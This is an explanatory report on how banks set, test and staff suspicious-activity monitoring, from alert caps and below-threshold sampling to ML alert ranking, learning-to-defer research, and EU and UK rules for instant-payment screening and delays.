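U.S. Bancorp had tied alerts to staffing more explicitly. In February 2018, the Justice Department and FinCEN announced settlements with the company and said its main subsidiary, U.S. Bank, had capped the number of alerts from its monitoring software. The bank based the caps on how many alerts its staff could handle, not on the risk of the transactions. The software ran fixed queries and scored how unusual a customer's activity was, so this was not a failure of modern machine learning.

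U.S. Bank also tested below its thresholds. In November 2011, its staff concluded that 30% to 80% of the transactions reviewed in these tests over the previous year had led to a SAR. The bank kept the caps and stopped the tests in April 2012. The Justice Department also found that the bank had concealed the caps from the OCC.

After the bank changed its system, it reviewed six months of earlier transactions. The review generated 24,179 additional alerts and led to 2,121 SARs, or about one for every 11 alerts. This rate is far below those in the tests, probably because the tests and the review covered different sets of transactions. A yield of 40% just under the threshold may therefore not hold further down. Even so, missing 2,121 reports in six months is a serious failure. The company paid $613 million to authorities, and in 2020 FinCEN fined the company's former chief operational risk officer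 $450,000.

The two banks' limits worked differently. At U.S. Bank, investigators saw a fixed number of alerts, so the effective threshold would have risen whenever suspicious activity increased. Bank of America had a fixed threshold, so more suspicious activity could still produce more cases. The practical result was similar because each bank kept its limit for years despite test results that supported more investigations.

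### How below-threshold testing works

Suppose the invented bank from the earlier examples, which raises an alert at 70 points, wants to know whether 70 is too high. It first lists the accounts that scored below 70 in the past year and divides them into bands, such as 60 to 69 and 50 to 59. It may also divide them by product or type of customer, because a low yield on salary accounts could otherwise hide a high yield on accounts that receive money orders.

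Next, the bank writes down how many misses it will tolerate. It might decide to lower the threshold if more than 5% of the accounts in a band would produce a SAR. Staff must choose this figure before they see the results, or they will be tempted to accept whatever rate they find. Legal 500 notes that Bank of America had no such objective tolerance for most of the period covered by FinCEN's order.

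The tolerance determines the smallest useful sample. If the true yield in a band is t, the chance that n randomly chosen accounts contain no SAR at all is (1 − t)^n. To bring this chance below 5%, the bank needs:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − t)

This gives 59 accounts for a tolerance of 5%, 149 for 2% and 299 for 1%. If none of the 59 accounts produces a SAR, the bank can be about 95% confident that the yield is under 5%. The size of the band has almost no effect on the number of accounts needed unless the band is very small.

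A sample of 59 can clear a band, but it is too small to measure how bad a problem is. It also raises false alarms. If the true yield is 3%, which is within the tolerance, the sample will contain at least one SAR about 83% of the time. A bank that finds one should therefore draw a larger sample and estimate the yield. The usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of the sample that produces a SAR and n is the sample size. If 40 accounts out of 100 do, the yield is 40%, give or take about 10 percentage points. With 160 out of 400, the margin is about 5 points.

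The bank then draws the accounts at random and gives them to experienced investigators without showing them the scores. It should mix these accounts with ordinary cases, since an investigator who knows that a file scored low may expect to find nothing. Each account needs a full investigation, because a two-minute look would produce few SARs and make the threshold appear safe even if it isn't.

Suppose 4,000 accounts a year score from 60 to 69, and a sample of 400 produces 160 SARs. The bank must file those reports, but it also has evidence that about 1,600 accounts in the whole band are reportable, with a plausible range of 1,400 to 1,800. Since the 40% yield is far above the 5% tolerance, the bank should lower the threshold to 60, search the earlier accounts in the band, and test the next band down, repeating these steps until it reaches a band within the tolerance. If the high yield comes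 from one underweighted factor, increasing its weight may be better than lowering the threshold for everyone.

One of this method's two main weaknesses is that the yield depends on investigators' judgement. A poorly trained team that misses signs of laundering will make the threshold look better than it is. The OCC found that Bank of America's BSA officer and staff lacked sufficient skills, which suggests that the bank's yields, though high, could have been underestimates.

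The second is that sampling works only where suspicious activity is fairly common. In the earlier example, where one payment in 100,000 was illicit, a random sample would need about 300,000 payments to have a 95% chance of including at least one illicit payment. Reviewing them at 20 minutes each would take 100,000 hours. Banks therefore test activity just under the threshold and need other methods for activity that scores zero, such as listing every product and checking whether any rule covers it. This check could have exposed the money-order gap without a review of any customers.

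### How a backlog grows

Lowering a threshold only helps if somebody can examine the additional alerts. A simple ratio shows whether a team can keep up:

load = arrivals / (staff × clearance rate)

A team's load is its arrivals (new alerts per day) divided by the number of analysts times the clearance rate (alerts each analyst finishes per day). The team has time to spare when the load is below 1, and the backlog grows when it is above 1. At 20 minutes an alert, an analyst clears 21 in seven productive hours, so the invented bank's 480 analysts can clear 10,080 alerts a day. They receive about 10,090, so their load is almost exactly 1, which leaves no room for illness, holidays or a busy week.

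Now suppose alerts rise by 20%, to 12,108 a day. The load becomes 1.2, and the team falls behind by about 2,000 alerts a day. At that rate, and if analysts always take the oldest alert first, the queue develops like this:

| Working days after the rise | Alerts waiting | Wait for a new alert, in working days |
|---|---|---|
| 21 (one month) | about 42,000 | 4 |
| 63 (three months) | about 126,000 | 13 |
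| 105 (five months) | about 210,000 | 21 |

The usual 30 calendar days for filing a SAR contain about 21 working days, and a bank that has not identified a suspect can take up to 60 calendar days. After one month, the backlog is 42,000 alerts and a new alert waits four days, which still leaves most of the filing period for an investigation. After five months, a new alert waits the full 30 days before anyone opens it. Bank of America had a backlog of about 200,000 alerts with no assigned investigator in 2024, according to Crowley and Priamursky. The invented bank's backlog would reach that size in just under five months, but Bank of America's waiting times also depended on how fast it cleared alerts, which could have been very different.

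The filing period starts when the bank knows, or has reason to suspect, that the activity is reportable. This can be later than the software's alert, because the FFIEC's examination manual explains that "initial detection" does not mean the moment a system highlights a transaction for review. On its own, this rule would let a bank postpone the deadline by leaving alerts unopened. The manual therefore also recommends a prompt review, and supervisors treat a long backlog as a failure of the bank's programme even if no report is technically late. Delay also makes reports less useful, since an account used to move money abroad in January may be empty and closed by June.

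Clearing the backlog takes more analysts than preventing it. The invented bank needs about 577 analysts, 97 more than it has, to keep up with 12,108 alerts a day. If it waits a month, it needs about 673 to keep up with new alerts and clear the 42,000 old ones within another month. Recruiting and training the extra analysts could easily take longer than a month.

A manager facing this load can instead raise the threshold until alerts fall by a sixth, which brings the load back to about 1. This costs nothing, takes effect overnight and makes the queue figures look healthy. Having analysts spend under 17 minutes on each alert instead of 20 would also reduce the load to about 1, but their reviews could be inspected, whereas nobody would see the alerts that the higher threshold prevented.

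### Priorities and caps

No bank can review everything, so setting a threshold to fit limited resources is not wrong in itself. If the invented bank spent 20 minutes examining each of its 10 million daily payments, it would need about 476,000 analysts. The authorities also have limited resources, and many weak reports could make the useful ones harder to find. In October 2025 FinCEN issued guidance on prioritisation, which Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End Developments in Anti-Money Laundering* lists among the agency's efforts to reduce compliance friction. FinCEN's proposed rule on banks' anti-money-laundering programmes is part of the same debate.

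A bank that sets priorities properly bases its staffing on the risks it needs to examine, whereas a bank that imposes a cap examines only as much risk as its staff numbers allow. Real budgets involve both calculations, so a bank's description of its own reasoning proves little about which approach it takes, and its behaviour is better evidence.

A useful check is whether the bank examines the riskiest items first. If items below the threshold have higher yields than items above it, as the SEC found for some of Event Processor's groups, the bank cannot defend the threshold as a good use of scarce investigators. Yield is not the only measure, because one report on a trafficking network may be worth more than 50 on small cash deposits, but a bank that makes this argument should be able to show that the cases it chose were more serious.

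Under a genuine priority system, more suspicious payments lead to more cases, or at least to a longer queue that managers can see. If payments grow by 16% and the number of cases does not change for three years, either a smaller share of payments is suspicious or somebody is adjusting the settings to match the number of cases staff can handle. Ranking the alerts above the threshold differs from adjusting the settings in this way, because a low-ranked alert stays in the queue and a person can review it later.

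Suppose a bank sets a tolerance of 5% and finds a yield of 8%, but needs six months to hire enough investigators. It could lower the threshold immediately, put the new alerts in a slower queue, record the delay, and tell its board and supervisor when it expects to catch up. Some reports would be late, but the bank would have treated the shortage as temporary, whereas U.S. Bank had similar information and stopped testing.

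Even this bank might be breaking the law, because the duty to report transactions that a bank has reason to suspect has no exception for staff shortages. The SEC argued that Merrill Lynch had reason to suspect certain low-scoring groups because its samples showed that some would produce SARs. Merrill settled, so no court tested the argument. One reasonable objection is that a sample with a 40% yield shows how many groups deserve a report but not which ones. Applied strictly, the SEC's reasoning would also turn any written tolerance above zero into an admission that the bank is ignoring suspicious activity. Yet without a written tolerance, neither the bank nor its examiners can say when a test has failed, and Legal 500 recommends that banks adopt one anyway. This seems the safer course, since both banks got into trouble for leaving the limit unchanged after finding a large number of misses,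 not for tolerating a small, measured number.

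## How alerts are ranked, closed and escalated

When activity scores above the threshold, the bank has to decide who will examine the alert, how soon and for how long. Some banks use a second model to score the alerts and do part of this triage. This can bring the worst cases to an investigator weeks earlier. If the bank also lets the model close low-scoring alerts, the model's cutoff acts as a second threshold, and the bank needs the same kind of testing to find out what it misses.

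### Four stages of review

Large banks usually divide money-laundering investigations into stages, so that quick reviews remove most false positives before anyone starts a slow one. The details vary, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

| Stage | What the person sees | What the person may decide |
|---|---|---|
| First review | The alert and the reasons for it, the customer's profile, recent transactions and earlier alerts | Close the alert or open a case |
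| Full investigation | All the customer's accounts, connected customers, company registers, news reports and answers from the branch | Close the case or recommend a SAR |
| SAR decision | The investigator's file and recommendation | File, decline to file, or send the case back |
| Quality control | A sample of finished work, including closed alerts | Reopen an alert or case, or send a reviewer for training |

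The BSA officer who decided whether to report the bakery would normally have read the investigator's file, not the account records behind it. If the investigator had left out the two earlier transfers, the officer would probably not have known about them.

Escalating a harmless alert wastes a few hours, and the investigator corrects the mistake, but when a first reviewer closes a suspicious alert, usually nobody looks at it again. Suppose the invented bank's reviewers receive 10,090 alerts in a day, of which 90 are justified, and open cases on 80 of the 90 and on 500 of the rest. Investigators will see all 500 unnecessary cases, but only quality control can catch the ten wrong closures. If it re-examines a random 5% of closed alerts, it will find one wrong closure every two days on average.

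First reviewers also need to know why the software raised the alert, which is harder to show for a machine-learning model than for a list of points. In *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* (2025), the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, recommends showing investigators the features that influenced the score and suggests that language models could summarise them. The group also wants analysts to be able to ask the customer questions, for instance through the relationship manager.

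### Records of decisions not to file

Most alerts end in a decision not to report, and banks have complained about the paperwork. Treasury Under Secretary John Hurley acknowledged in September 2025 that the government had expected "an increasingly onerous level of documentation" for these decisions, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*. Three weeks later, FinCEN (2025) and four agencies that supervise banks and credit unions published joint answers to common questions about suspicious activity reports.

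Regulators confirmed that a bank has no duty to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. FinCEN had encouraged such records since at least 2006 but never required them. If a bank keeps them, a short statement will usually do, though a complicated investigation may justify more.

Two other answers reduce the work that follows an alert. A cash deposit close to $10,000 does not by itself require a SAR, because the bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer designed it to avoid a currency transaction report. A bank that has filed a SAR need not separately review whether the activity has continued, provided its ordinary monitoring is reasonably designed to detect this. Banks that still follow the older guidance on continuing activity file the first report by day 30 after detection, wait 90 more days, and file the next report by day 150.

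The answers change neither the law nor supervisory expectations, so they don't protect a bank that closes alerts it had reason to report. A bank that trains models on past decisions also has its own reason to keep a short note of why an analyst closed each alert. A developer can tell from the note "invoice for oven seen" that the analyst closed the alert on evidence, while the word "closed" alone could equally mean that she ran out of time.

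### How a second model ranks alerts

To build a ranking model, developers collect past alerts and label each one, typically 1 if it led to a SAR and 0 if an analyst closed it. They add features such as the rules that fired, the age of the account and the number of earlier alerts. An algorithm, often gradient boosting, learns which combinations preceded a SAR. The developers then test the model on alerts from later months, which were left out of the training data, and use it to estimate the probability that each new alert will end in a SAR.

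A bank can keep a points-based system as the first layer and add machine learning to it. The Wolfsberg Group's *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* (2024) calls the added machine learning a "booster" model. The Group's 2025 statement recommends combining rules for well-defined risks, models trained on past outcomes, and models that detect unusual patterns in unlabeled data.

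The software should group alerts by customer before ranking them. Each of the bakery's three alerts might have looked like an ordinary busy week, with a 5% chance of ending in a SAR. Together they show money repeatedly arriving and leaving within a day, and the model might give the group a 30% chance. Grouping also stops three analysts from reading the same file. However, a group can look new whenever another alert joins it, so the bank should count its deadlines from the oldest alert.

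The bank can then sort the groups into queues. If each group contains one alert, a good model might divide the invented bank's daily alerts like this:

| Queue | Alerts | Justified alerts | Precision | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | Straight to full investigation |
| Middle | 5,090 | 28 | 0.55% | First review, highest scores first |
| Bottom | 4,000 | 2 | 0.05% | Hold or close automatically |

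Ranking alerts saves no labour if analysts eventually read them all. It changes only the order, which matters when an urgent alert might otherwise wait three weeks. The savings come from the bottom queue, whose 4,000 alerts would occupy about 190 of the bank's 480 analysts at 20 minutes each.

A bank that holds these alerts keeps them open without assigning anyone, and scores them again when the customer does something new. A hold needs an end date and a person responsible for what happens then. Otherwise it only delays closure, as it did at Bank of America, where low-scoring alerts expired after 13 months. A bank that closes these alerts automatically loses two justified alerts a day, if the table is right. But the bank cannot fill in the table's third column for alerts that nobody reads.

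### Ranking fraud alerts by money saved per minute

For payment fraud, there is a simple rule for deciding which alert an analyst should take next:

priority = (p × L) / t

Alerts can be ranked by pL/t, where p is the probability of fraud, L is the loss that a review could still prevent, and t is the time the review takes. Suppose alert A has a 2% chance of a $50,000 loss and takes 30 minutes to review. Its expected loss is $1,000, or about $33 per minute. Alert B has a 40% chance of a $500 loss and takes 5 minutes, so its expected loss is $200, or $40 per minute. B goes first, although A involves a hundred times as much money. In an hour, an analyst could review two alerts like A and prevent an expected $2,000 of losses, or 12 alerts like B and prevent an expected $2,400.

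The order depends heavily on the estimate of p. If the true probability for A were 2.4% instead of 2%, the two alerts would tie, and at 3% A would go first. The model therefore has to be calibrated, meaning that about 2 in 100 of the alerts it scores at 2% should be fraud. Many models that rank alerts well are poorly calibrated, so a bank that uses their raw scores in this formula could get the order wrong.

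The rule also assumes a steady supply of alerts that can wait. If the analyst has only 30 minutes left and both payments will leave at the end of her shift, she should examine A, because preventing a $1,000 loss is better than preventing a $200 loss. Finally, the formula treats every review as successful and ignores customers whose legitimate payments are on hold. A bank can correct for both problems by multiplying the expected loss by the chance that the analyst reaches the right answer in time, and by giving extra priority to payments where a delay would do the most harm.

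### Why the rule does not work for money laundering

A bank normally loses nothing when a customer launders money through it, and it may earn fees. Because L, the bank's loss, would be close to zero, every money-laundering alert would have a priority close to zero, and the bank would never review any of them. But the bank must report suspected money laundering regardless of how much it stands to lose.

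Replacing L with another number doesn't solve the problem. If the bank used the amount of money involved, a $6,000 transfer to a terrorist group would rank below a $500,000 property purchase with the same probability. If it used the expected fine, its priorities would depend on where examiners were likely to look.

Ranking alerts by SARs per hour favours reports that take little time, although it seems more faithful to the law. Suppose an alert on cash deposits takes ten minutes to investigate and has a 30% chance of producing a SAR, while an alert on a suspected trafficking network takes five hours and has a 60% chance. The cash alerts produce 1.8 SARs per hour on average and the network alert 0.12, so an analyst who followed this ranking would not reach the network alert until she had cleared all the cash alerts.

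The Treasury also wants banks to spend less time on minor matters. When FinCEN announced the October 2025 answers, Hurley said the Treasury would continue reforms to "de-prioritize low-value activity". The answers left the reporting duty unchanged, so a bank can use a ranking to decide which suspicious activity to examine first, but not to avoid reporting the rest. A defensible ranking would combine the chance that an alert leads to a SAR, the seriousness of the suspected crime and the days left before the deadline. The bank would also reserve some investigators for long cases.

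### Learning to defer

The rankings above do not account for differences between reviewers. One analyst may be good at spotting forged identity documents and another at checking trade invoices, and some alerts may be easier for the model than for either analyst. In an approach called learning to defer, an algorithm decides whether the model or a person should handle each case, and which person.

The basic version has one model and one analyst. Let x stand for the features of an alert, y for the truth, h for the model's answer and m for the analyst's. A second component, the rejector r, equals 1 if the analyst decides the case and 0 if the model does. The algorithm tries to minimise the expected number of errors:

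expected errors = E[(1 − r) × 1(h ≠ y) + r × 1(m ≠ y)]

The expression 1(…) equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so each case counts only the mistakes of whoever decided it. The best rule is to defer to the analyst when the analyst is at least as likely as the model to be right on that kind of case. If the model gives a 90% probability that an alert is harmless and the analyst gets 85% of such alerts right, the model should decide. An older method, rejection learning, uses only the model's confidence. If that confidence is 60% for an alert on a complex invoice, and analysts get only 55% of those alerts right, rejection learning would send the alert to an analyst because the model's confidence is low, while learning to defer would leave the decision to the model.

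For rare crimes, researchers weight each error by its cost, since a missed fraud usually costs more than an unnecessary refusal. They also need workload limits, or the algorithm would send every alert to the best analyst. Suppose Ana would be right 95% of the time on either of two alerts, while Ben would be right 90% of the time on the first and 60% on the second. If Ana has time for only one, she should take the second and leave the first to Ben. The expected number of correct decisions is then 1.85, compared with 1.55 if they swap.

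### Feedzai's tests with simulated analysts

Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, has published two studies that apply these ideas to bank fraud. Both use simulated analysts because suitable records of real analysts' decisions are not public.

*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) uses a million synthetic applications to open a bank account, generated from anonymised real ones. It simulates 50 analysts by changing the correct answers at rates that depend on the application. Some analysts follow a machine-learning model's score closely, some rely on very few features, and some are more likely to wrongly refuse older applicants. The model scores each batch of applications. The system then declines the 5% with the highest scores, sends the next highest to analysts until they have no time left, and accepts the rest.

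The researchers ran 300 test scenarios that varied in batch size, the share of cases that people reviewed, team make-up and the number of absent analysts. On a scale that weighted missed frauds about 19 times as heavily as wrong refusals, the model alone had a loss of 918. When a mixed team received its cases at random, the loss fell to between 746 and 768. Two methods that tried to match cases to each analyst's strengths had losses of 765 to 790, and did worse than random assignment in every reported setting with a mixed team. Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to show who was good at catching them. The better of the two methods did beat random assignment when all the analysts had simple, predictable habits.

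The model alone wrongly refused applicants in one age group about three times as often as those in the other. Random assignment widened this gap slightly, while the better matching method mostly left it unchanged or narrowed it a little.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) had more success in a second study, *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. They gave teams of nine simulated analysts a stream of fraud alerts from the same synthetic data. They first assigned alerts at random and recorded about 2,900 decisions per analyst, then used these to train a single model for the whole team to estimate how likely each analyst was to be right on a given alert. An optimisation program then chose the best assignments for each batch within each analyst's workload limit.

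Across six scenarios with different alert rates and error costs, the method reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. It was significantly better than the alternatives in five scenarios, and the result in the sixth was inconclusive. In one of the two scenarios with the standard error costs, mistakes cost 4.58 units per 100 alerts when the model decided every alert, 4.0 with random assignment and 3.4 with the method. Both the method and the rival form of learning to defer did noticeably worse with less training data.

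Both studies test how to distribute work within a team whose members have different strengths, and random assignment proved surprisingly hard to beat. They are not evidence that human review improves fraud decisions, because the researchers chose how often the simulated analysts were wrong. The 2024 study deliberately made each analyst's decisions better on average than a policy of refusing every flagged applicant. It also limited the model to roughly a tenth of the alerts, although software can handle as many as a bank wants.

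The 2024 paper also raises two practical problems. Some methods train the model only on the cases it is likely to decide itself, so it would be poorly trained for the other cases if half the analysts were ill and it had to decide those too. And if the algorithm gives the hardest alerts to the best analyst, her error rate will rise and her manager may give her a lower rating. Alves and colleagues propose giving every analyst some randomly chosen alerts, so that managers can compare analysts fairly and developers can see whether analysts' habits have changed.

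### Newer methods for limited and tired reviewers

A bank may not know its analysts' strengths in advance. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, estimate them as the analysts work. Their rule gives each task to the analyst with the highest μ − λ, where μ is the analyst's estimated accuracy on that kind of task and λ is a penalty that rises when the analyst has received more than their share of tasks. In the example with Ana and Ben, a penalty of 0.1 for Ana would give Ben the first alert and Ana the second.

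Wu and colleagues' method made fewer errors than random assignment across image, text and tabular tasks, and the workload limits helped it learn because everyone kept receiving some work. On medical images, its error rate was about 23% when it split the work equally between two models, compared with an optimistic benchmark of 16% for a system given the models' strengths in advance. But they assumed that the correct answer was available immediately. A bank may wait weeks for a fraud victim to complain, and it may never find out whether a suspected case of money laundering was real.

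A reviewer's accuracy can also change during a shift. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) treats workload control as a way to prevent mistakes from fatigue and overwork. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) goes further and adjusts each assignment to the reviewer's recent results. It cites a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's system outperformed standard learning to defer in tests on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, again with simulated experts. To copy it, a bank would need to check its analysts' decisions within hours, perhaps with planted alerts.

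*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies queues in a setting where a language model answers questions and can pass any of them to human experts. The language model should pass on a question when the expected loss from its own mistake outweighs the combined expense of the review and the added delay for questions further back in the queue. As the queue grows, the experts therefore receive fewer questions. This is sensible for a customer-service desk, but in anti-money-laundering work it would raise the effective threshold for review whenever analysts fell behind, which is close to what U.S. Bank did with its alert caps.

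### What a model cannot learn from unread alerts

Saketos and colleagues also describe a problem that applies to automatic closure. People supply correct answers only for the questions they review. If early results happen to make the model look reliable on some type of question, the system stops sending that type for review, so there are no further answers that could correct the impression.

In a bank, the early results may be wrong because of the analysts. Suppose they have always regarded florists as harmless and spend five minutes on each florist's alert. Of 1,000 alerts, 50 deserve a SAR, but the analysts find only ten. A model trained on their decisions will estimate the chance that a florist's alert deserves a SAR at 1% instead of 5%. If the bank automatically closes everything below 2%, nobody reads another florist's alert. Next year's training data then contains no new evidence about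 florists, so the estimate stays at 1% even if those analysts leave.

Saketos and colleagues address this with a system that acts on a low estimate of the model's accuracy and keeps sending cases for review until it has enough results to justify a higher estimate. This works in their theory partly because it assumes the experts are always right, whereas five-minute reviews of florists would only confirm the mistake.

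A bank can get a similar benefit by sending a random sample of low-ranked alerts to experienced investigators without showing them the scores. Developers should then weight the results in training to correct for the sampling. If the bank reviews one low-ranked alert in ten, each result must count ten times, or low-ranked alerts will be heavily underrepresented in the training data.

A 10% sample of the 4,000 alerts that enter the invented bank's bottom queue each day means 400 reviews. At 20 minutes each, these take 19 analysts, or a tenth of the labour that automatic closure saved. If two alerts a day in the queue are justified, the sample will find one every five days on average, and the chance that it finds none in a month of 21 working days is about 1.2%. A 1% sample needs only two analysts but has a 66% chance of finding nothing in a month, which managers could easily mistake for good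 news. If each alert needs a full investigation of several hours, the 10% sample takes far more labour, and the bank would have to spread it over a longer period.

Sampling burdens a busy team, since at most one of the 400 daily reviews will find anything, and usually none will. Banks can reduce the burden by sampling more heavily just under the closing score and among types of customer that analysts have rarely examined. They can also train the model on suspicions that began outside automated monitoring. The 2024 Wolfsberg Group statement recommends using cases that staff opened by hand and law enforcement orders to produce records, as well as SARs from automated monitoring. For example, a police inquiry about a florist would add at least one correct label to the data.

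### How many past reports a new system may miss

The Wolfsberg Group opposes a rule of thumb it calls "no SAR left behind", under which a bank may replace its monitoring system only if the new one would have caught everything the old one led it to report. The Group argues that banks already file many suspicious activity reports (SARs) defensively, to protect themselves from regulators, and that no reliable evidence shows a proportionate increase in useful information for the authorities. In a July 2024 statement, it said that a system designed to catch all suspicious activity (100% recall) will probably be ineffective, and that giving up some past cases may help a model find more valuable ones.

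The Wolfsberg Group's August 2025 sequel applies this to replacing an old system with a new one. The group wants a bank to define what it expects of a new model, including precision, recall and coverage of serious crimes, and to agree how much suspicious activity the model may miss. It sees little value in running the old and new systems side by side, and prefers to test the new one on historical data.

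Its point about defensive reports is plausible, but the Group's members also pay for the investigations and would save money by doing fewer. Where the authorities give no feedback, the 2024 statement suggests judging a SAR by signs such as the complexity of the investigation, so banks would largely be assessing their own work. Bank of America also accepted a "permissible" loss of SARs when it recalibrated its system. A bank that wants to distinguish itself from that case needs to set its tolerance for lost SARs before it sees the results, and to keep testing afterwards.

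Historical data is a weak substitute for this testing. It contains outcomes only for activity that somebody examined, so it can show which past SARs a new model would have missed, but not whether its new alerts are justified. According to the 2025 statement, experts will probably have to rate a sample of these alerts. The Group's definition of recall has the same weakness because it counts only known suspicious activity. In the invented bank, a second model that keeps 88 of the 90 justified alerts has a recall of 98% by this definition, although the two systems together catch 88% of the 100 illicit payments.

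In the best-documented case of below-threshold testing, at Bank of America, samples from just under the threshold revealed a very high rate of missed reports. This does not fit the view in the Group's 2024 statement that lowering a threshold slightly, for example by 10%, is unlikely to reveal much. The Group makes a stronger case for also using such reviews to try out entirely new models, since a small change to an old rule cannot reveal a crime that the rule was never designed to find.

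The 2025 statement draws on member banks' experience but names no bank and gives no measured results. The U.S. Bank and Bank of America cases include measured yields, but these come from the banks' own reviews and concern fixed queries and points-based scores, not machine learning.

A bank's own announcement about a new model needs careful reading. Suppose the invented bank reports that it has cut alerts by 60% and kept 95% of its SARs. Precision would rise from 0.9% to about 2.1%, and the workload would fall by more than half. The bank's report could be accurate even if the model had learned to ignore florists, because the bank had rarely filed SARs on them. An outsider would learn more if experienced investigators examined a random sample of the dropped alerts and the bank published the share that led to a SAR.

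## Payments that settle before anyone can review them

Ranking alerts helps only if there is time to review them. A bank must answer a shop's card terminal within seconds, and an instant transfer in euros must reach the recipient within ten seconds, so an analyst who needs 20 minutes cannot take part in either decision. People therefore do most of their work on these payments beforehand or afterwards, although some countries let a bank hold a suspicious payment long enough for a person to investigate.

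### Card payments

When a customer taps her card, the terminal sends the amount and card number to the shop's bank, which passes them through a card network to the bank that issued the card. The issuing bank checks her balance, scores the payment for fraud, and sends its answer back by the same route. In an invented example where the whole exchange takes two seconds, the issuing bank might have half a second, and its fraud model a tenth of a second.

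A model can work this fast because the bank prepares most of the information in advance. After each payment, software updates a profile of the customer's usual shops, amounts and locations, and the model scores the next payment by comparing it with that profile. Depending on the score, the bank approves the payment, refuses it or asks the customer to prove her identity. Many banks also run fixed rules alongside the model, such as refusing all payments at a shop where criminals have just copied cards.

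The customer learns of a refusal before anyone reviews it. The bank may text her to ask whether the payment was genuine, and if she confirms it, the software lifts the block and she can try again.

Fraud managers oversee the system as a whole. The invented bank handles 10 million payments a day, or about 7,000 a minute. A badly written rule that wrongly refuses 1% of them turns away about 70 customers a minute, or 2,100 in half an hour. A manager can stop this quickly only if an alarm tracks the refusal rate and she is allowed to disable the rule without calling a meeting. Trading systems that act at similar speed need similar controls.

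A card payment can still be reversed after it is approved. The money usually moves between the banks a day or more later, and the card networks' dispute procedures may allow the customer's bank to claim it back. Instant transfers are much harder to reverse because the recipient can send the money on within a minute.

### Instant transfers in euros

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), usually called the Instant Payments Regulation, made instant transfers a standard service. Banks in the euro area have had to receive them since 9 January 2025 and send them since 9 October 2025. For banks in other member states, the dates are 9 January and 9 July 2027. Banks may not charge more for an instant transfer than for an ordinary one, so customers have little reason to choose the slower option.

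| Step | Time available | Who can still stop the payment |
|---|---|---|
| The customer enters the recipient's name and account number, and the banks check that they match | No limit for the customer, though her bank must check immediately | The customer |
| She authorises the payment and her bank receives the order | The ten seconds begin | Her bank's software |
| Her bank checks the conditions and her balance, reserves or debits the money, and sends the payment | Immediately | Her bank's software |
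| The recipient's bank makes the money available and confirms this | Before the ten seconds end | The recipient's bank's software |
| Her bank restores her account if no confirmation has arrived | Immediately after the ten seconds | The payment has failed |

The name check happens before the ten seconds begin, so it is the only step that leaves a person, the customer, time to think. If the name she entered almost matches the account holder's, her bank shows her the real name. If it does not match, the bank warns her that the money may go to someone else. The bank may not use the check to stop her from authorising the payment, but it must explain how ignoring the warning affects her right to a refund.

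The check can catch a mistyped account number, or a fraudster who poses as the customer's builder but gives an account held in another name. It is little help if the fraudster has already persuaded the customer to pay the person who really holds the account.

Customers can also ask their bank to set a maximum amount for instant transfers, per day or per payment. But they can raise the limit whenever they like, with immediate effect, so a fraudster on the phone can talk a victim through raising it.

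### Checking customers instead of payments

An analyst checks a possible sanctions match by comparing details such as birth dates and addresses. The bank can hold an ordinary transfer while she does this.

Instant transfers left analysts no time to review flagged payments. The regulation's preamble explains that banks which screened the payer and recipient of every transfer flagged a very high number of payments. Most involved nobody on a list, but the banks could not verify this in time and rejected them. Analysts were nominally responsible for the matches, but the software's initial match decided the outcome.

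Since 9 January 2025, each bank offering instant transfers has had to check its own customers against the EU's lists of people and organisations subject to asset freezes and similar restrictions. It must do so at least once every calendar day, and immediately after any change to the lists takes effect. During an instant transfer, neither bank may check the payer or recipient against these lists again.

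This lets analysts review possible matches without holding up payments. Suppose the hypothetical bank has 5 million customers, and 0.1% of names produce a false match. Screening its 10 million daily payments would raise 10,000 alerts a day, many of them about the same people, whereas screening its customers would raise 5,000 alerts once. After clearing these, analysts would only need to review alerts caused by new customers, changed customer details or new names on the lists. They would also have time to check the customer's passport and earlier correspondence.

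But mistakes now have larger effects. If an analyst wrongly confirms a match, the bank may freeze the customer's whole account instead of stopping one payment. If she wrongly clears a match, every later instant transfer can go through, and the other bank may not repeat the check that might have caught the error. Updating promptly also matters more; late updates contributed to Bank of America's sanctions settlement. Member states must set the maximum fine for breaking the screening rule to at least 10% of annual turnover for firms and at least €5 million for individuals.

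The ban on screening during a payment covers only this type of EU sanction. Banks may still check instant transfers to comply with other sanctions, including those of non-EU countries, or with money-laundering law. A bank that follows American sanctions could still face matches that nobody can resolve in ten seconds. Each year, banks must report the share of payments they reject because of the EU's asset freezes. The European Commission must assess by 9 October 2028 whether the rule prevents unnecessary obstruction of payments.

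### The UK's four-day delay

Since 30 October 2024, British law has let banks delay some suspicious payments, which gives people time to review them. CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)* (2024), a law firm's summary, describes the delay as up to a further 72 hours. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) puts the limit at the end of the fourth business day after the bank receives the order.

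Suppose a customer orders a £20,000 transfer on a Monday. To delay the payment, her bank must establish by the end of Tuesday that it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by somebody else. By then, it must normally also tell her about the delay, the reason for it and any information it needs from her. It must make or refuse the payment by the end of Friday.

An unusual payment does not meet this test by itself. The FCA treats it as a reason for further enquiry, and expects a suspicion to rest on facts, not speculation. Banks may take their software's assessment into account, so the guidance does not strictly require a person to form the suspicion. But banks may use the delay only to contact the customer or others, such as the police or the recipient's bank, and must pay as soon as they establish that they should. They therefore cannot leave payments in a queue because they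 have too few investigators.

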